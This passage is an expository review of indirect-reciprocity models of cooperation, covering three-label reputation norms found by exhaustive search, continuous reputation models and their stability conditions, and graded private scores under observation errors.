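In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, a later paper by two of the three economists (Fudenberg and Wolitzky 2024), players see only whether past encounters succeeded or failed. An encounter succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate, and otherwise fails. If Ana meets someone who will defect, the encounter fails whatever she does, so she strictly prefers to defect too, even when g = l. Her record can then worsen because of whom she met, much as under shunning. The model limits this damage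 by having each failure turn a good record bad only with a certain probability.

If players live long enough, the highest possible share with good records is

(1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p).

For g = 0.25 and p = 0.98, this is 99.3%, so partners cooperate in 98.6% of encounters. Cooperation is impossible if p is below 4g/(1 + g)², which is 0.64 here, or if g is above 1. In the donation game, g is above 1 when b is less than twice c.

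Recording the partner's act, or the joint outcome, works only if both partners act. In the donation game with a single donor, the recipient does not act, so observers still need to know the recipient's reputation, as they do under the leading eight.

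## Do the rules behind the leading eight hold with three reputations?

Ohtsuki and Iwasa found the leading eight by testing every two-label norm, and Murase and colleagues repeated the search with three labels on the supercomputer Fugaku. The three labels have no order, unlike the steps on Tanabe and colleagues' scale, so an act may move a donor from any label to any other. There are 64,573,605 assessment rules up to third order, counting rules that differ only in the names of the labels as one. Each can be paired with 512 action rules, which gives 33,061,685,760 norms.

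### How the search worked

The rest of the model, including public assessment, is the same as in the model that produced the leading eight. A donor who intends to help fails with probability 0.001. Observers assign a wrong label with the same probability, and the two wrong labels are equally likely.

Murase and colleagues put each norm through five steps.

1. They let everyone follow the norm, starting with a third of the population under each label, and calculated how the three shares change until they settle.
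2. From the settled shares, they calculated how often the norm prescribes help.
3. They discarded the norm if this was less than 99% of encounters.
4. They added a tiny group of deviants with a different action rule, worked out how often these deviants carry each label under the community's assessment rule, and compared their average payoff with everyone else's.
5. They repeated the comparison for all the other action rules and kept the norm only if its followers earned more than every kind of deviant.

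The 99% threshold keeps norms under which refusals are about as rare as errors and excludes those under which refusals shrink only with the square root of the error rate. That square root is about 3% here. The version of shunning that Tanabe and colleagues found to work with a neutral label would miss the threshold, since donors help in only 87% of encounters under it at this error rate.

The last step is stricter than the earlier test with eight action rules, because the 512 rules include Self and every other fixed way of responding to the two parties' labels. A donor who randomizes among these rules earns a weighted average of their payoffs, so randomizing cannot beat the best single rule. Three-valued image scoring fails this test.

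The labels had no meaning before the search. Afterward, Murase and colleagues called the most common label "good." They used "bad" for the label that a good donor receives for refusing to help a good recipient, and "neutral" for the remaining label.

They tested b/c at 1.1, 1.5, 2 and every whole number up to 10, and 2,067,861 norms, about one in 16,000, passed at all of these values. With two labels, eight of 2,080 norms pass, or one in 260. Some other norms passed only at certain values, and a few stopped being stable as b/c rose. For example, if refusing to help a bad person damages a donor's reputation, she may do better to help him once a good reputation is valuable enough.

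The figure of two million overstates how many different ways there are to sustain cooperation. Under most of these norms nearly everyone is good, so a donor and recipient who are each neutral or bad meet only a few times in a million encounters, or a few dozen at most. There are four such pairings, and in each the norm assigns one of three reputations to each of two acts, which gives nine possibilities. Up to 9⁴ = 6,561 norms may therefore differ only in situations that almost never arise, but the percentages below count all of them separately.

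### How many people are neutral

Few people have a bad reputation under any of the successful norms, and their share is proportional to the error rate μ. The share of people with a neutral reputation varies much more from norm to norm, and Murase and colleagues used it to sort the norms into three classes.

| Class | Neutral share as errors become rare | Norms | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Shrinks in proportion to μ | 2,005,161 | 97.0% |
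| C2 | Shrinks in proportion to √μ | 51,363 | 2.5% |
| C3 | Stays constant | 11,337 | 0.5% |

In C1, people become neutral only after an error, or after meeting someone whose bad label came from an error. They almost always meet a good person next and soon stop being neutral, so the share of neutral people stays close to the rate at which errors create them.

In C2, meetings between good and neutral people leave the number of neutral people unchanged. Under one such norm, a good donor who helps a neutral person becomes neutral, while a neutral donor who helps a good person becomes good. The two kinds of meeting are equally common, so their effects cancel out. The neutral share x falls only when two neutral people meet, which happens in a fraction x² of encounters. Errors create new neutral people at a rate of about 2μ, directly or through bad people, so x settles near √(2μ). Making errors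 a hundred times rarer would therefore reduce x only tenfold. For μ = 0.001, the formula gives 4.5%, close to the 4.3% that Murase and colleagues calculated.

Recovery from a disturbance is also slow in C2. Without further errors, the neutral share would take about 90 donor turns per person to fall from 10% to 1%. If neutral people became good at their next turn as donor, it would take two or three.

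In C3, good and neutral people are both common, and they help each other. Under 2,754 of these norms, a good donor who helps a good person becomes neutral and a neutral donor who helps a neutral person becomes good, so half the population ends up neutral. Under another 3,003 norms, helping across the two labels also always makes the donor good. A donor then becomes neutral only when both people are good, so the neutral share x satisfies x = (1 − x)², which gives 38%. Under a further 2,139 norms, the two groups affect each other's size only through errors, and the shares take on the order of 1/μ turns to settle.

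A neutral label can be common without affecting how a norm works. In 5,199 of the C3 norms, merging good and neutral into one label gives a norm that works like the leading eight. Good and neutral in these norms are like gold and silver labels for people who are equally good.

### Partial justification and gradual forgiveness

With a third label, observers can partly justify a refusal or gradually forgive an offender. Murase and colleagues call justification partial if a good donor who refuses to help a bad person, as the norm prescribes, becomes neutral rather than bad. In C3, where both good and neutral people are in good standing, justification is partial if observers excuse the refusal for donors with one of these labels but label donors with the other as bad. Forgiveness is gradual if a bad person needs more than one step, on average, to return to good standing.

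| | Immediate forgiveness | Gradual forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Full justification** | 52.1% | 20.1% |
| **Partial justification** | 14.2% | 13.6% |

Nearly half the successful norms therefore depart from the leading eight in at least one of these ways.

Partial justification works as long as bad reputations don't keep spreading. In one C3 norm, half the donors who refuse a bad person become bad themselves. Each bad person therefore leads to half a new one on average, then a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the bad share only doubles, from 0.15% to 0.30%. Under image scoring with two labels, all such donors become bad and the sum has no limit. In C1, even if every donor who refuses a bad person loses her good reputation, the loss spreads no further, because she becomes neutral and anyone who then deals with her can stay good.

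Chance can do part of the same work with only two labels, as Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, found. Suppose a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good with probability p, and a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good with probability r. A bad person needs 1/r turns as donor to recover, on average, and has as many turns as recipient in the meantime. Each of those turns makes another donor bad with probability 1 − p. Bad reputations die out if (1 − p)/r is less than 1, or

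p + r > 1.

This is one of the conditions that Murase and Hilbe derived for stable cooperation, and they point out the resemblance to three-label norms. But r can't exceed 1, so with two labels at least some donors who refuse bad people must stay good. The only exception Murase and Hilbe found is that every such donor can become bad if observers also make the refused person good again at the same moment. This requires b to be more than twice c. With three labels, a donor can lose her good reputation every time she refuses a bad person, even at b/c = 1.1, and the recipient's reputation doesn't have to change.

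### Three norms that look wrong

Murase and colleagues describe three successful norms that few people would have proposed. Each entry in the table gives the prescribed act and the donor's new label, then in parentheses the label she would get for doing the opposite.

| Donor and recipient | Penalty for punishers | Apology by refusing | Unequal cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good meets good | help → good (bad) | help → good (bad) | help → good (bad) |
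| Good meets bad | refuse → neutral (neutral) | refuse → good (neutral) | refuse → neutral (bad) |
| Good meets neutral | refuse → good (good) | refuse → good (bad) | help → neutral (bad) |
| Bad meets good | help → good (bad) | help → neutral (bad) | help → good (bad) |
| Neutral meets good | refuse → good (neutral) | refuse → good (neutral) | help → good (bad) |

The payoffs below assume b = 5 and c = 1. They leave out further errors, but they show why each prescribed act is the best available.

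**Penalty for punishers.** Ana is good and meets Bo, who is bad. Her path through the labels is:

good → refuses Bo → neutral → refuses a good person → good

While Ana is neutral, good donors refuse her too, even though she did what the norm prescribes. On average, she misses one gift worth b = 5 before her next turn as donor. She then refuses to give, which saves her c = 1, so being neutral lowers her payoff by b − c = 4.

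She can't avoid this loss by helping Bo, because she would become neutral anyway and lose another 1. The donor who refuses Ana stays good whatever he does, so he also saves 1 by refusing. But if a good donor refuses a good recipient, the donor becomes bad and loses a gift worth 5. She then has to help someone to recover, which reduces her payoff by as much as the help she would have given while good. Refusing therefore saves her 1 but loses her 5, so helping is better.

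Under some related norms, neutral people still receive help, and they may refuse a good person once without penalty. The neutral label is then worth c more than the good one, and donors receive it as a reward for refusing bad people. Tanabe and colleagues could not have found such a norm because they assumed that neutral ranks between good and bad.

**Apology by refusing.** Suppose that Ana fails to help a good person. She returns to good standing in two steps:

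bad → helps a good person → neutral → refuses a good person → good

In the second step, Ana completes her apology by defecting, which is what got her into trouble. If she helps again instead, she stays neutral. This looks absurd, but a habitual defector gains nothing from the rule, because a player can lose the bad label only by helping.

Over the two steps, Ana misses two gifts from others and gives one fewer herself, so a bad reputation is worth 2b − c less than a good one, or 9. Refusing a good person saves her c, so it leaves her worse off if 2b − c is greater than c, which is true whenever b is greater than c.

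Murase and colleagues write that a binary norm could not allow an apology by defecting, because constant defectors would then do better than everyone else. This is true only at low benefits. The "secondary sixteen" binary norms allow such an apology and can be stable when b is more than twice c. The three-label search required stability at b/c = 1.1, where these binary norms fail. The neutral label adds a step at which the offender has to help, which makes apology by defecting workable at low benefits too.

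**Unequal cooperators.** The last norm belongs to C2. Ana is good and meets a neutral recipient:

good → helps a neutral person → neutral → helps a good person → good

Ana becomes neutral without having refused anybody. Good donors still help her, but neutral donors don't, because two neutral people refuse each other. With 4.3% of the population neutral, she receives slightly less help than a good person while giving almost as much. She loses about 0.16 on average before her next turn as donor makes her good again. If she had refused the neutral recipient instead, she would have become bad and lost almost 5. Neutral donors also do best to refuse neutral recipients, since that makes them good and saves 1.

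Murase and colleagues describe this as inequality that arises spontaneously among cooperators. It grows with the error rate, and when each kind of error occurs 5% of the time, about 22% of people are neutral. Who is neutral at any moment depends on whom each person happened to meet last. The disadvantage is temporary, because every neutral donor who follows the norm without error becomes good at her next turn.

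Errors also lead to more refusals under the first two norms, even though these norms are stable. Each prescribes 5.5 refusals per thousand encounters, compared with 2 for a C1 norm that works like the leading eight. These numbers grow roughly in proportion to the error rate, so at 2%, the rate in many other models, they would be about 10% and 4% of encounters.

### How many of the simplest norms are really new

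Only 33 of the successful norms are second-order and so ignore the donor's own label. None is first-order, so observers still need to know the recipient's reputation. Murase and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 become simple standing or stern judging when two labels are merged. The merged labels are good and neutral in 12 of these norms, and neutral and bad in the other nine.

Seventeen of these 21 norms also pass the stricter version of the merging test. In the other four, observers approve of helping one kind of disreputable person but not the other, so these norms combine simple standing toward the first kind with stern judging toward the second. Because nobody who follows these norms helps either kind, the difference never shows in an established population and affects only how much a deviant loses.

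The other 12 norms do not merge. In six of them, people become neutral only when observers make a mistake, and they lose the label the next time they act correctly toward a good person. Donors who meet a neutral person become bad, but this happens in only about one encounter in 2,000, so these norms are nearly the same as the binary ones.

The remaining six norms are second-order variants of the penalty for punishers. A donor who refuses to help a bad person becomes neutral, and others then refuse to help her and stay good. The neutral label thus marks someone who deserves no help but whom others can refuse without harming their own reputation, which neither binary label could do. Among the simplest norms, the extra label changes how people regularly treat one another in only six of 33 cases.

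### What remains of the four properties

The four properties of the leading eight all have counterparts among the three-label norms, three of them in a looser form.

| With two labels | With three labels |
|---|---|
| Good people help one another and stay good | A cooperating majority maintains itself, but may include neutral people and change labels |
| Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad | Observers still identify defectors |
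| A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good | Good donors still refuse bad recipients, but may lose some standing for it |
| A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good at once | Forgiveness may take several steps, at least one of which requires helping |

Murase and colleagues list the identification of defectors without qualification, but it holds fully only for good donors. "Bad" is by definition the label that a good donor gets for refusing a good recipient, so the finding is that this label has to bring worse treatment. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to help. Under the leading eight, any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, whereas under the apology by refusing, a neutral donor who does so becomes good.

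The successful norms share the four relaxed properties, but a norm can have all four and still fail, because its other entries must also make each prescribed act worth more than the alternative. Murase and colleagues conjecture that the same four properties will hold for more than three labels, where an exhaustive search is infeasible.

### What the stability test leaves out

The search assumes public assessment. In their work on opinion synchronization, Murase and Hilbe tested two of the successful three-label norms, including one related to the penalty for punishers, while varying how people observe one another. When observations are solitary, so that one observer's opinion is never tied to another's, neither norm can sustain evolutionarily stable cooperation.

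Because assessment is public, the search also includes only deviants who act differently, not ones who judge differently. If Ana privately thought it unfair to penalize people for refusing Bo, her view would have no effect on anyone's reputation. The test therefore can't show whether people would keep judging as the norm prescribes, which matters most for norms that seem unjust.

Each comparison involves one established norm and a very small group of deviants. Murase and colleagues did not examine lasting mixtures of action rules, although most of the cooperative populations that Tanabe and colleagues found at low benefits were mixtures. Murase and colleagues also fixed the error rates at 0.001 for the stability tests. Glynatsi and colleagues have since derived exact stability conditions for any error rate, but only for two labels, and they expect the mathematics to be much harder with more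 labels.

A stable norm also has to become common. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, studied how norms evolve when they compete with many others. According to the Max Planck Society's *In subdivided communities cooperative norms evolve more easily*, the winner was a simple norm that treats helping as always good and refusing as bad, unless the refusal is meant to discipline a defector. This is close to simple standing, and it gives no reason to expect that a population would arrive at a norm in which people apologize by refusing to help.

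People or machines would also have to learn how to act under the norm. Geng and colleagues showed that reinforcement learners who start out always defecting can learn the action rule of each of the leading eight, provided that observers already judge by the matching assessment rule. With nearly complete information about reputations, the learned behavior is stable if learners weight the next round's payoff, relative to the present one, by more than c/b. Adding a third reputation raises the number of label combinations a learner has to master from four to nine. Under the penalty for punishers, four of those nine together occur in only about 12 of every million encounters once the norm is established, so a learner would get almost no practice in them unless people experimented or made mistakes much more often.

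## What changes when reputation is a continuous quantity?

The three-label search assumes public assessment, but in the continuous model that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, each person keeps a private opinion of everyone, including herself. A deviant can therefore judge differently as well as act differently, but their mathematical analysis covers only small errors and deviants who follow almost the same norm as everyone else.

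### Two functions instead of two tables

Opinions and gifts both range from 0 to 1. When a donor gives 0.6, the donor loses 0.6c and the recipient gains 0.6b. A table can't list every case, so a norm consists of two smooth functions.

- The judging function A(x, y, z) is an observer's new opinion of the donor. It depends on her earlier opinion of the donor (x), the amount given (y) and her opinion of the recipient (z).
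- The giving function B(x, z) is the amount a donor gives. It depends on her opinion of herself (x) and of the recipient (z).

An observer sees each act with probability q and otherwise keeps her earlier opinion. Lee and colleagues consider only norms with A(1, 1, 1) = 1 and B(1, 1) = 1, under which a population of perfectly good people stays that way if nobody errs.

To convert a binary norm, they keep its rules wherever every number is 0 or 1 and interpolate in between. Simple standing becomes

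A = 1 − z(1 − y) and B = z.

A donor gives in proportion to the recipient's reputation. Her own reputation becomes 1 minus the product of the recipient's reputation and the amount she withheld. If she gives 0.6 to someone with a reputation of 0.5, she withholds 0.4, and her reputation becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

### When a small blemish fades

Suppose errors have pushed opinions slightly below 1, to 1 − ε. This close to full cooperation, only five slopes matter. Each is how steeply a function falls when one of its inputs drops slightly below 1.

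| Slope | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A_x | How far a donor's old blemish survives a full gift to a good person |
| A_y | How much a donor's reputation suffers if she withholds from a good person |
| A_z | How much a donor's reputation suffers if she gives in full to a blemished person |
| B_x | How much less a donor gives when she thinks less of herself |
| B_z | How much less a donor gives when she thinks less of the recipient |

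If everyone stands at 1 − ε in everyone's eyes, donors withhold (B_x + B_z)ε. The observer marks the donor down by A_y times that amount, by A_xε for the old blemish and by A_zε for the recipient's. So after one round, in which observers judge everyone once, the gap has shrunk if

A_x + A_z + A_y(B_x + B_z) < 1.

Both functions are at their maximum, so none of their slopes is negative. If the largest gap in anyone's opinion is ε, every new gap is therefore at most ε times the same sum, even when people disagree. Lee and colleagues derived the condition from the eigenvalues for populations of two to five people and conjectured that the same pattern holds for larger populations.

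### When a slightly stingier deviant loses

Now let Ana give η less than the norm prescribes, and take B_x = 0 to keep the algebra short. Observers' opinion of her settles at a gap of A_yη/(1 − A_x). Others give her B_z times that gap less than before, which costs her b for every unit, while her stinginess saves her cη. She is worse off than the rest if

b/c > (1 − A_x)/(A_y B_z).

A positive B_x multiplies her savings and her losses by the same factor, so the condition does not change. The condition also covers a deviant who judges a little too harshly, since her low opinions make her give less. But in her case A_x + A_z must be below 1, or her opinions keep falling and the approximation fails.

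The probability q appears in neither condition, although Nowak and Sigmund's model required q > c/b. Their donors helped anyone whose record they didn't know, whereas here people fall back on an earlier opinion, so missed observations only slow the dynamics. Lee and colleagues chose q = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 1 for a simulation so that the older condition would fail. Half of the 50 players followed simple standing, and the other half marked people down by about 0.02. The harsher half earned less, even with both kinds of error at 10%.

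When A_x, A_z and B_x are all zero, the two conditions combine into

c/b < A_yB_z < 1.

People have to react strongly enough to make withholding unprofitable, but weakly enough for small losses of reputation to fade. Suppose A_y = B_z = 0.9, a slightly forgiving version of simple standing, with b = 5 and c = 1. If everyone's reputation is 0.9 instead of 1, donors withhold 0.09 and observers lower their reputations by 0.081. The gap shrinks to 81% of its size each round, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 11 rounds. If Ana gives 0.1 less than others, she saves 0.1, but her reputation drops by 0.09 and she receives 0.081 × 5 = 0.405 less. She would break even at b/c = 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Simulations of this norm matched that threshold when observers made no errors. Perception errors raised the threshold, and more so when observers also missed some acts.

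Slopes that look harmless can prevent a population from recovering. Lee and colleagues tested A_x = 0.2, A_y = 0.9, A_z = 0.1, B_x = 0.2 and B_z = 0.8, which give a sum of 1.2. They started a fifth of opinions at 0.9 and the rest at 1, and the population never recovered.

### The leading eight have no margin

Most of the properties that define the leading eight reappear as conditions on slopes.

| Binary property | Continuous condition |
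|---|---|
| Good people help one another and stay good | A(1, 1, 1) = 1 and B(1, 1) = 1 |
| Observers identify defectors | A_y = 1 |
| Donors refuse bad recipients | B_z = 1 |
| Bad donors apologize by helping good people | B_x = 0 |
| Observers forgive them at once | A_x = 0 |

With these slopes, the sum in the recovery condition is 1 + A_z, so none of the eight norms meets it. Under simple standing, L1, L4 and L7, a good donor who helps a bad person stays good, so A_z is 0, the sum is exactly 1, and the first-order test is inconclusive. Under stern judging, consistent standing (L2), L5 and L8, the same donor becomes bad, so A_z is 1 and a small gap roughly doubles each round. Lee and colleagues point out that these four norms also recovered slowly from a single disagreement in earlier simulations with binary, private opinions.

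Justified defection is missing from the table because it involves two changes at once, a smaller gift and a recipient with a worse reputation. Image scoring makes no allowance for justified defection, yet it has the same five slopes as simple standing. Suppose Ana gives 0.9 to Bo, whose reputation is 0.9. Her new reputation is 0.90 under image scoring and 0.91 under simple standing, because Bo's slightly lowered reputation excuses only a tenth of what she withheld. With only two labels, Bo would be bad, and observers would excuse Ana's refusal entirely. On a continuous scale, justification therefore has the least effect when almost everyone is nearly good, as is usually the case in a cooperative population.

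Under stern judging, Ana's reputation is 0.82, because observers object both to what she withheld and to what she gave. Everyone in this example agrees about everyone's reputation, so public assessment would not prevent the decline.

### What the second-order test decides

Lee, Murase and Baek (2022), in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, kept the terms in ε² as well. For the leading eight and image scoring, the gap then changes each round by about

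A_zε − (A_yz + A_xz + B_xz)ε².

The new coefficients measure the effect of two inputs falling together. A_yz is positive if a recipient's lowered reputation excuses a smaller gift. A_xz is −1 under L4 and L7, where observers disapprove when a bad person helps another bad person, and this cancels the benefit of justification. B_xz is 1 if two bad people are supposed to help each other, as under L1, and this speeds up recovery.

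The middle column below comes from setting every opinion to 0.9 in the interpolated rules. Lee and colleagues started their simulations with 50 players whose opinions were random values between 0.9 and 1.

| Norm | A gap of 0.100 becomes | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.082 | Recovers |
| Simple standing (L3) | 0.090 | Recovers |
| L4 | 0.099 | Recovers extremely slowly |
| L7 | 0.100 | Stops short of recovery |
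| Image scoring | 0.100 | Stops short of recovery |
| Consistent standing (L2) | 0.164 | Gets worse |
| L5 | 0.171 | Gets worse |
| Stern judging (L6) | 0.180 | Gets worse |
| L8 | 0.181 | Gets worse |

The second-order formula predicts no recovery under L4, and Lee and colleagues suspected that higher-order terms caused the slow decay. The interpolated rule confirms this, since the gap shrinks by ε³ per round when everyone has the same reputation.

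The three verdicts on which the leading eight differ all matter in the continuous model, but at different orders. The verdict on a good donor who helps a bad person determines the result of the first-order test. If that verdict is favorable, the verdict on a bad donor who helps a bad person determines the result of the second-order test. The verdict on a bad donor who refuses to help a bad person appears only at order ε³, where it distinguishes L4 from L7.

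Even the norms that recover do so slowly. Under simple standing, a gap of 0.1 takes about 90 rounds to shrink to 0.01, compared with 11 under the forgiving version. If new errors lower the average opinion by 0.0001 per round, the gap settles near 0.01, which is the square root of that amount and a hundred times the drop in a single round. Under the forgiving version, it would settle at about 0.0005.

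In *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity*, Mun and Baek (2023) applied the same correction to deviants who make up a noticeable share of the population. The first-order formulas divide by the norm's margin of stability, so they break down when that margin is zero. In one case they solved for image scoring, a minority who marked people down slightly brought everyone's opinion of everyone to 0. Under simple standing, opinions settled above 0. But with a little generosity added, harsh judges earned less than the rest under both norms and blends of the two, unless c was almost as large as b.

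### The deviant who gives in full

Image scoring passes that payoff test, which shows that the test is narrow. With two labels, unconditional helpers undermine image scoring. They treat good people as discriminators do, so the two strategies earn the same in a population where everyone has a good reputation, and the first-order comparison can't rank them. Lee and colleagues simulated deviants who judged with different slopes, but those deviants still gave as simple standing prescribes.

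With the interpolated functions, someone who gives more than the norm prescribes can do better than those who follow it, which the comparison misses. Suppose errors have lowered everyone's reputation to 0.9 under simple standing, with b = 5 and c = 1. Someone who follows the norm gives 0.9 and ends up with a reputation of 0.91. If Ana gives 1 instead, she gives up 0.1 more but ends up with a reputation of 1, which brings her an extra 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. She therefore does better than the followers, whereas with two labels she would do slightly worse.

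More generally, each unit she gives to a recipient with reputation z costs her c and raises her own reputation by z, which is worth bz. Under simple standing, she therefore does best to give everything to anyone whose reputation is above c/b, here 0.2, and nothing to anyone below, even though the model allows gifts of any size.

The method also doesn't cover larger differences between norms. To first order, a close variant's advantage doesn't depend on how common it is, so a variant that can invade can take over. But when Lee and colleagues mixed L1 with L8, L1 did better only if it was in the majority. The method also leaves out stable norms in which many people stay far from good, such as the three-label norms that keep half the population neutral.

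### Is graded reputation responsible?

The model makes both reputation and action continuous, and many of its results come from graded action. Suppose reputations stay continuous but donors either help or refuse, with a cutoff at 0.5. If everyone has a reputation of 0.9, everyone gets help. Simple standing and image scoring then return all reputations to 1 in one round, and stern judging keeps them at 0.9, whereas with graded action it lowers them to 0.82. Graded action also lets small reputation losses spread under simple standing, because donors give slightly less to people whose reputations are slightly below 1.

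The interpolated rules also equal the average verdict of the binary norm if x, y and z are treated as independent probabilities of being good or of helping. Mun and Baek give this as one reason for using a continuum, since an attempt to help that fails one time in ten amounts to giving 0.9. Under this interpretation, nobody needs to hold a graded opinion, and justification is weak because the donor and the observer are independently uncertain about Bo, so they seldom both think he is bad at the same time.

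Other ways of interpolating between 0 and 1 give different slopes. *The Reciprocity Gradient* criticizes the usual interpolation for blurring the boundaries between a norm's verdicts, and replaces it with S-shaped curves that are steep near 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. With the steepness used there and giving proportional to reputation, stern judging settles at about 0.98, and the sum in the recovery condition is roughly 0.15 instead of 2, so small losses of reputation are quickly repaired. But because the curves are almost flat near 1, giving slightly less barely lowers a donor's reputation, and a slightly stingy deviant would profit unless b were about 13 times c. In noisy simulations with public assessment, average reputation was 0.968 with the S-shaped curves, compared with 0.962 for binary stern judging. The instability of stern judging near full cooperation is therefore partly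 a result of the interpolation.

Later work has not separated these effects. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) keeps both opinions and gifts continuous and studies how forming a shared reputation affects stability. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes only reputation continuous, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents still either cooperate or defect. But those agents learn their behavior and respond to groups of neighbors, so a comparison with the leading eight would mix several changes. In *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025), each player rates each neighbor from 0 to 100, combining direct experience with the average opinion held by their shared neighbors. A direct test would keep the population, norm and errors fixed while making first opinions, and then gifts, continuous.

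## Do graded scores protect cooperation when people disagree?

The mathematical analysis of the continuous model leaves out frequent errors and outright defectors, but simulations can include both. Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who had only two labels for each other, and most of the leading eight failed under private assessment. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced the labels with private scores in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). They kept almost everything else the same, so comparing the two studies is an unusually direct test of graded reputations.

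In the main simulations of both studies, 50 players each keep their own opinion of everyone, including themselves. Both studies set b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and the recipient always observe the donor's act, and every other player has a 90% chance of observing it. Anyone who observes an act has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Attempts to help never fail.

### How one misreading spreads

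Suppose everyone thinks well of everyone else. Ben helps somebody, but Ana misreads the act and now thinks Ben is bad. This disagreement can spread in two ways. First, if Ana is the donor and Ben the recipient, she refuses to help him, as her norm prescribes. Everyone else still thinks Ben is good, so they think badly of Ana for refusing. Second, under L2, L5, L6 and L8, a good donor should not help a bad recipient, so if Dev helps Ben, Ana thinks badly of Dev too.

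Hilbe and colleagues found that if nobody makes another mistake after this and everyone sees every act, the population always returns to full agreement under L1, L2, L3 and L5. Under L6 and L8, there is a 1 in N chance, or 2% with 50 players, that Ana ends up thinking badly of everyone else while they all think badly of her. This split is permanent because neither norm gives a bad donor any credit for helping a bad recipient. The others go on helping one another, but Ana sees only bad people helping bad people. L4 and L7 can lead to the same split, but the chance is negligible in a population of this size.

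Recovery also takes time. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, Ben usually only has to help someone again, and his next turn as donor comes after 50 rounds on average. Under the other four norms, people who help Ben in the meantime lose Ana's good opinion and have to regain it themselves, so the recovery time grows as N log N instead of N. For L6 and L8 it is exactly

N(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N) − N,

or about 175 rounds for 50 players.

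Mistakes are too common for a population to cope with such delays. About 45 people see each act, and with 5% noise, more than two of them misread it on average. Under the most forgiving norms, Ben needs 50 rounds to clear his name, and in that time players make more than a hundred new mistakes.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Followers of L6, or stern judging, formed essentially random opinions of everybody, and followers of L8 thought everyone was bad. Followers of L2, or consistent standing, could still tell defectors from others, but they thought well of only 57% of other L2 followers.

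### How a score absorbs mistakes

In the model of Schmid and colleagues, each player gives every other player a whole-number score from −R to R. A player who approves of an act raises the donor's score by one, and a player who disapproves lowers it by one, unless the score is already at the end of the scale. Scores of 0 or more count as good and lower scores as bad. Players use only these two labels to decide whether to help and to judge others, so they can follow the leading eight without changing the rules. The main simulations use R = 5, which gives eleven levels.

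If Ana now misreads Ben's gift, she lowers his score, but it usually stays at 0 or above, so she still helps him when they meet and approves when Dev helps him. Ana and Dev may disagree about Ben's score, but this doesn't affect their next decisions as long as they agree on his label.

The balance of upward and downward steps that gave the shares on Tanabe and colleagues' three-step scale also shows how much protection this gives. If Ben always deserves approval and observers misread 5% of his acts, each level is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times rarer than the level above it. Ben has a bad label only if he is at least R + 1 steps below the top, and for error rate ε the share of observers who give him one is about

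(ε/(1 − ε))^(R+1).

The table gives the exact shares, along with the price of this protection.

| Levels | Observers who wrongly think Ben is bad, 5% noise | The same, 10% noise | Observed refusals before a top-rated player becomes bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 1.1% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.14% | 3 |
| 11 | 2 in 100 million | 2 in a million | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first extra level. The last column assumes that the player refuses good people and observers read each refusal correctly. With eleven levels, someone who has fallen to −5 also needs five approved acts to become good again, compared with one when there are two labels.

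The protection depends on how many levels count as good. Schmid and colleagues kept R at 5 and varied the threshold, and the results hardly changed for thresholds from −2 to +4. At +5, where only a perfect score counts as good, players cooperated less with their own kind. A player then loses her good label after a single misreading, as in a binary system. At +4 there are two good levels, and the share of misjudgments is below 0.3% according to the formula.

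Players also judged one another far more accurately with graded scores. An earlier version of this work, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021), gives the percentages for populations split equally among followers of a norm, unconditional helpers and defectors. With eleven levels, L2 followers thought well of all fellow L2 followers, 99% of unconditional helpers and no defectors. Followers of stern judging, whose opinions had been random under binary scores, thought well of all fellow followers, 98% of unconditional helpers and 3.5% of defectors.

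Recovery from a single disagreement also became faster. Schmid and colleagues used seven levels and, as before, allowed no further errors. Recovery time was proportional to N for all eight norms, at about N rounds for L1, L3, L4 and L7 and about 1.3N for the other four. With 50 players, 1.3N is 65 rounds, whereas stern judging with two labels had needed 175. When Dev helps the misjudged person, he now loses only one point with Ana, and in large populations nobody refuses to help before agreement returns.

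### Which norms gain

Accurate opinions do not guarantee that a norm will spread. In both studies, players could switch among one of the leading eight, unconditional help and unconditional defection, and they tended to copy players who earned more. New strategies appeared so rarely that everyone used the same one most of the time. The last two columns of the table show how often the population followed each of the leading eight under binary scores (from Hilbe and colleagues) and graded scores (from Schmid). The other columns give the three verdicts on which the eight norms differ.

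| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of time, two labels | Share of time, eleven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% | 83.7% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | 0.5% | 16.8% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% | 18.7% |
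| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| L7 | good | bad | bad | 24.4% | 84.1% |
| L8 | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% | 69.0% |

The binary figures for L2 and L8 overstate how well they sustain cooperation. L8 followers all think badly of one another and never help, so they earn the same payoffs as defectors. L2 followers remain common but often refuse to help one another, and average cooperation rarely exceeds 65%. With eleven levels, L1, L2 and L7 followers nearly always help their own kind, so cooperation averages about 85%, even though L2 is slightly less common than with binary scores.

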